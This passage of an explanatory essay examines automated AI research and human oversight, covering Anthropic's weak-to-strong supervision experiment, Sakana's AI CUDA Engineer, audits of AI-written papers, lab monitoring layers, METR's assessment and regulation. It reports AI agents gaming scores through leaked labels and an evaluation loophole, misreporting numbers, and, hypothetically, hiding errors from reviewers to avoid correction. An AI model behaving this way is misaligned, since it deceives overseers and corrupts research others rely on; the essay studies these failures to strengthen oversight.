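where $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Anthropic chose the problem partly because a program can grade the outcome. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own environment, and shared their findings and code. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that they reached a PGR of 0.97. An unsigned web summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports a human baseline of 0.23 after seven days of work and a cost of about $18,000 for the agents. In the example above, raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would take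 the student from 64.6% to 79.4%.

The OECD entry exists because the agents also discovered ways to raise the score without solving the problem. PGR is vulnerable to this because the evaluator uses the same correct labels that the method has to do without. If information about those labels reaches the student, the score rises but the purpose is defeated. Someone has to read the method to tell this kind of improvement from a real one, because the score looks the same in both cases.

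The genuine improvement may also have been narrow. The experiments used small Qwen models. When Anthropic tried the agents' method on a production version of Claude Sonnet, the gain was half a point, which was not statistically significant, according to the web summary. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says in its headline that the results vanished in production. The method may have depended on peculiarities of the small models, or the production model's training may already have provided most of the method's benefit. The half-point result can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't prove that the method had no effect. Karpathy's twenty changes did speed up the training of a larger model, so improvements found in small experiments can transfer.

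*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later project that kept the format and added checks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 compete to fix a known fault in a model's behaviour. Each agent must write up its method as a short paper, and a monitor must approve the code before training begins. A separate evaluator prevents the agents from accessing the held-out data. The monitor addresses the weakness of a purely numerical score by examining how an agent intends to get its result.

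In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes low-level programs for GPUs and keeps the fastest. The company reported that many of these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Within days, outside programmers tried the published code and could not reproduce some of the gains. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a weakness in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened the evaluation and began revising its paper. The scoring was entirely automatic, and the error was discovered only because people ran the programs independently.

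### Research that nobody audits

The rates in these audits vary widely. In one study, 5% of one agent's papers and 77% of another's had numbers that didn't match the files, even though both agents had the same guidelines and topics. No single figure could summarize how often AI research is wrong. None of the audits drew its runs at random from the research that AI agents do, and most automated loops run inside companies or on private machines and never produce a paper.

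The error rate in that unaudited work could be lower or higher. It could be lower because audits often use difficult, open-ended tasks, on which agents have more incentive to invent or exaggerate results, while a loop that tunes settings against a well-built external score has fewer opportunities to do so. It could be higher because errors that look ordinary attract no attention. Programmers investigated the AI CUDA Engineer because a hundredfold speed-up is extraordinary and the code was public, but nobody would have had a reason to check a false 2% gain in a private project.

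Auditors also miss errors in the runs they do examine. If two auditors work independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all errors, the total is $24/0.6 = 40$. Together they found 36, so about four remain.

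The estimate is too low if the auditors share blind spots. Suppose there are another 20 errors of a kind that neither can recognize. Their lists and the overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 40 when the true total is 60. Two AI auditors from related models are likely to share blind spots, so a small estimate of the remaining errors could be falsely reassuring. Errors that both are merely less likely to notice also lower the estimate, but by less.

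A company that keeps its trace logs could at least measure the errors that its auditors can recognize. If careful auditors found a serious error in 50 of 250 randomly chosen finished runs, the rate for all its finished runs would be about 20%, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points.

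## Human oversight of research done by AI

Human oversight can range from a person approving every experiment before it runs to nobody looking at all. A random audit of finished runs is a fairly light form. Karpathy's two-day run of about 700 experiments, from which the loop kept 20 changes, gives an idea of how much of a person's time each form would take. The table assumes ten minutes for each item and an hour for a final write-up.

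| Degree of review | What a person examines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each experiment | All 700 proposals | 117 hours |
| Approval at set stages | The plan, the scoring code and the 20 changes the loop wants to keep | 4 hours |
| Audit of a sample | 35 runs chosen at random | 6 hours |
| Review of the final claim only | The write-up | 1 hour |
| None | Nothing | 0 hours |

A person who approves each experiment can stop a bad one, such as a plan to download a dataset that contains the test answers, before anything depends on it. But the approver sees only the proposal, so they can't catch a scoring bug that shows up only in the output, or selection bias, which comes from the number of attempts rather than any single one. The approvals would also take more than twice as long as the run.

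When approval is required at set stages, a person checks the work where a mistake would affect the most later steps. In the dashcam project, an hour spent reading the faulty evaluation code at the start might have saved most of the work. This kind of review misses good ideas that the loop wrongly discards, because they never reach the reviewer.

Auditing a random sample of runs is a good way to find faults that recur. If a fault affects a share $q$ of all runs, the probability that a sample of $n$ runs includes at least one affected run is about $1-(1-q)^n$. For a sample of 35 runs, that is 97.5% if the fault affects a tenth of all runs, but only about 30% if it affects one in a hundred. If the decisive mistake is in just one of 700 runs, a sample of 35 has a 5% chance of including it.

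A reviewer who sees only the final claim can object to a tiny dataset, a single random seed or a nonsignificant result presented as "no effect". Invented numbers and omitted reruns are much harder to detect without the trace log. Without human review, an external score still stops some errors, but nobody checks whether it measures the right thing.

### What the laboratories publish

It's hard to find out how much human review happens inside AI companies, because most of their figures measure how much of the work AI does or how fast the models improve.

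The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports the company's claim that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024. The claim is about software in general, not research specifically. A reviewer can also approve correct code that runs a badly designed experiment.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and it describes people as still involved in the parts that AI is automating. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But a person can steer an agent without checking its output, or review a change without having contributed to it, so the figure doesn't show how many changes were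 reviewed.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term refers to AI systems that help build their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google promised to keep human oversight and did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

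Both accounts could be right if AI helped more with the three models released after Argon, or if it helps a great deal with some tasks but little overall. The October report is better evidence because its conclusion is based on an assessment, while the interview's conclusion apparently is not. However, both accounts come from the company.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Neither target measures how much faster OpenAI's research has become or how much of it people check.

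Anthropic publishes more detail in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

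To get the 26%, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level of automation. Claude therefore graded the company's reliance on Claude. An error that both copies make, such as mistaking a routine sign-off for real supervision, would distort the figure. People could measure the distortion by regrading a few dozen categories themselves.

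The same release describes two layers of monitoring. One checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total. The other reads completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. This figure doesn't measure how many research results people check, because the monitors look for dangerous behaviour and researchers presumably read some of their own agents' work. But the arrangement depends on the automated ranking, so if the monitor doesn't detect a certain kind of problem, the transcripts that contain it won't be among the 50. Adding a few randomly chosen transcripts each week would let Anthropic estimate what the ranking misses.

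### An outside check on one company

METR has examined Anthropic's statements about automated research several times. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the case also relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

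For the next assessment, METR's staff saw much more of that evidence. Over eleven weeks between August and October, they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied about two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

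The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a judgement it calls substantially uncertain.

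Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Automated research does best on such tasks, so the result may not carry over to work that is harder to score.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which makes the assessment more credible than a company's own statement. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right ones.

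The access made a difference because the scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. With public models alone, one could still argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for confirmation.

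A doubling of the rate of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

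In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

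At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows a statement based on expectation, but this one can't count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

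These figures all describe the speed of research, which could in principle increase with either more review or less. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates what the speed implies for each researcher. Part of a model's improvement comes from more computing power, so doubling the overall rate of improvement requires finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding those methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner.

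If that is right, each researcher is responsible for about ten times as much work as before. The estimate depends heavily on the simple model behind it. Kwa, also of METR, argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research progress. Kwa's analysis is a small example of the change in reviewing habits, as it includes a note that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

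### Reviewing capacity

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

This is mildly encouraging, but if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays constant, the number of reversals doubles too. And a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. In ordinary software, a crash or a customer's complaint often reveals the mistake. When test data leaks into training, the score improves and nobody complains, so reversals would be a poor measure of errors in research code.

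*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking. A Google DeepMind essay on AI agents likewise describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. The survey records what scientists believe about their own work, and METR distrusted staff estimates of this kind in Anthropic's February report. It also covers scientists in general, many of whom need a laboratory to test an idea. In machine learning, an agent can run the test itself, so more of the backlog would be finished results that nobody has checked.

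A short calculation shows how quickly checking becomes the bottleneck. Suppose it takes a share $c$ of a project's time and AI makes everything else $g$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{c + (1-c)/g}.$$

If human checking takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project becomes 3.6 times faster, and checking takes up 71% of the remaining time. Even if the rest took no time, the project would be only five times faster. Halving the checking would raise the speedup from 3.6 to 5.6 without any improvement in the AI, which is a strong temptation for a company racing its competitors.

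### The case for a human reviewer

People in the field disagree about how much is at stake. Newman, Khan and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, describe some observers who expect fully automated AI research to impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The case for human review doesn't require the more dramatic view. It has four premises:

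1. AI checks miss some of the errors that AI researchers make, because the two share blind spots.
2. A loop builds later experiments on the errors it has accepted.
3. People catch some of the errors that AI checks miss.
4. Catching those errors is worth the time it takes.

If all four hold, a person should review at least the results on which later work depends.

There is good evidence that AI models share errors, but most of it comes from short questions with known answers, and we don't know how much their errors overlap in real research code. Almost by design, a research loop builds on any error it accepts, such as a false score or a false conclusion. Some of these errors disappear when a later change overwrites them, and a score computed outside the loop limits how far the others can spread.

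Most of the evidence that people catch faults that AI checks miss comes from individual cases. Outside programmers found the fault in Sakana's GPU programs, and people eventually found the faulty evaluation code in the dashcam project. These cases can't show how often people miss such faults. A proper test would give people and AI reviewers the same flawed runs, the same logs and the same amount of time, then count the flaws that only one group found.

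Even a fairly careless person can be useful if that person makes different mistakes from the AI. If two AI evaluators each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share of flaws that both miss is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$. If the second evaluator is instead a person who misses half of all flaws, independently of the AI, the share that both miss is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. The person is therefore the better second check if $\rho$ is above 0.375.

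The average error correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.39. Using one method, Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. On the available numbers, a human reviewer would do roughly as well as the AI judges. The human would do worse if fluent explanations mislead people and AI alike, because both would then tend to miss the same errors.

Whether the time is well spent depends on what the person reviews. In the earlier example, where 30% of results were flawed and one evaluator missed 20% of the flaws, 8% of accepted results were flawed, or an average of 1.6 in every 20 accepted changes. A person who reviews all 20 and catches half of the flawed ones would remove 0.8 on average, in a little over three hours. Reviewing all 700 experiments would take 117 hours, and most of the additional flaws would be in results the loop had already rejected.

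### Objections to human review

People also often miss errors. The programmers who worked on the NanoGPT speedrun overlooked an ignored setting for months until an AI agent found it. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, the second rejected about half of those that the first had accepted. Reviewers may also stop paying attention if nearly everything they see is fine. Their performance should therefore be measured, for instance by planting a few known flaws in the work they receive. Human review can still be useful despite these errors, because the calculation above already assumed a reviewer who misses half of the flaws.

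Waiting for human approval slows a research loop most when its experiments are short. A loop that runs twelve experiments an hour will do less than a tenth of the work if it waits an hour for each approval. Alternatively, a person can review accepted changes while the loop continues, and roll the code back if one turns out to be bad. This wastes some computing power whenever the person finds an error, but is probably worthwhile if errors are rare. Reviewing afterward isn't suitable for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a result or giving an agent access to outside systems.

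A more serious objection is that running code can catch more than reading. When the agents' journal turned referees' criticisms into scripts, about half of the major criticisms overturned a study's headline conclusion, which the referees could not have known from the text. An AI reviewer can write and run such a script in minutes, while a person may need a day.

Someone still has to choose which automated tests to run. For instance, recomputing an accuracy from saved output will confirm a false number if the output is wrong. This suggests giving people the test results and asking them what the tests left out, which would also be a better use of their time than reading code line by line.

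### Research that has no score

The four premises matter more when no test can settle the question. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how hard they are to evaluate. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend.

Research that aims to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy or training speed, is the easiest to evaluate. Experimental science is harder because someone has to judge whether an experiment supports its interpretation, but researchers have established ways of doing so, including replication and testing new predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest. An example is an argument that a certain training method will still produce honest behaviour once models are much more capable than people. No current experiment can settle such a question directly, and experts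 disagree about what a good answer would look like.

Suppose an agent proposes a faster training method and a new argument that a future model will be safe. A training run will show within days if the method doesn't work, but the first clear sign that the argument is wrong may be the future model's behaviour, by which time people may be relying on the model. Until then, the only check on the argument is readers' judgement, and a system trained to produce text that readers approve of may become persuasive faster than it becomes correct.

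Because of this difference, AI could become more capable faster than it becomes safe. Much capabilities research has a score, so loops can automate it early, while the parts of safety research that lack one have to wait for human reviewers. METR's factor of two is consistent with this concern, since it applies to well-specified tasks.

A score for a safety problem helps only if it accurately measures the problem. A method that performed very well in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision produced no clear gain on a production model.

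An agent might also have aims of its own. If it wanted to avoid correction, it would put its errors where reviewers are least likely to look, instead of making them more or less at random as a careless agent does. Conceptual work has many such places. Carlsmith treats this danger as separate from poor evaluation because having more expert reviewers would not by itself remove it.

Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that AI could do some conceptual research. Much of alignment research is experimental, and automating that part could produce better tools for evaluating the rest, such as methods for detecting when a model misleads its reviewers. Researchers could also practise evaluating arguments whose flaws are already known. It is uncertain how well their results would predict their performance on new arguments, because known flaws are likely to be easier to see.

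### Rules inside the laboratories

Anthropic's threshold measures the pace of research, not how many results a person has checked. The company itself decides whether it has met the threshold. METR can contradict it in public, but only with access that Anthropic grants and evidence it agrees to release. The stock-market filing adds some outside pressure, because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in one.

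Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research done by Claude. This could reduce dependence on occasional reviews. The evaluators' independence will depend on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes and on who can end the arrangement.

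The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The high level requires stronger security. At the critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group assesses the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

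### Rules for papers

Scientific conferences control a much later stage, and their rules mainly concern responsibility and disclosure. ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. The organizers can reject a paper without review if its authors break these rules. NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist on matters such as code, data and statistical uncertainty, but the 2025 version lets them withhold their code if they explain why.

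The preprint server arXiv does not accept AI systems as authors and holds the human authors responsible for the content. Since October 2026 it has also limited each submitter to two papers a month, a stopgap announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Its moderators enforce both rules. The cap saves them time, but it applies to careful and careless papers alike, and a laboratory with many members can still submit many papers.

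None of these rules would have exposed the identical reruns in Epoch AI's test, because a paper can disclose that an AI wrote it and still omit how many runs it took. Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require trace logs and code with any AI-generated paper. Editors could enforce this by refusing incomplete submissions.

The proposal has drawbacks. Logs can contain private data or trade secrets, and an author could edit them before submission. The computer that runs the experiments could make editing harder by sending each entry to an outside server as the work happens. Reviewers would also need time or software to read the logs, although investigators could later use even logs that nobody read at first.

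### Laws that reach internal research

Most automated research inside companies never becomes a paper, so only company policy or law can govern it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers some of it. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from models that evade oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

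The act concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company could comply fully while its research loops accumulated false results, as long as those results didn't create a catastrophic risk. The act also lets the company choose how much human review to use.

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. A voluntary code of practice under the act asks the developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks throughout a model's development, including the risk that people lose control of it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises how companies meet the act's obligations. It is less clear how far those obligations cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, and such a model may run most of the company's experiments.
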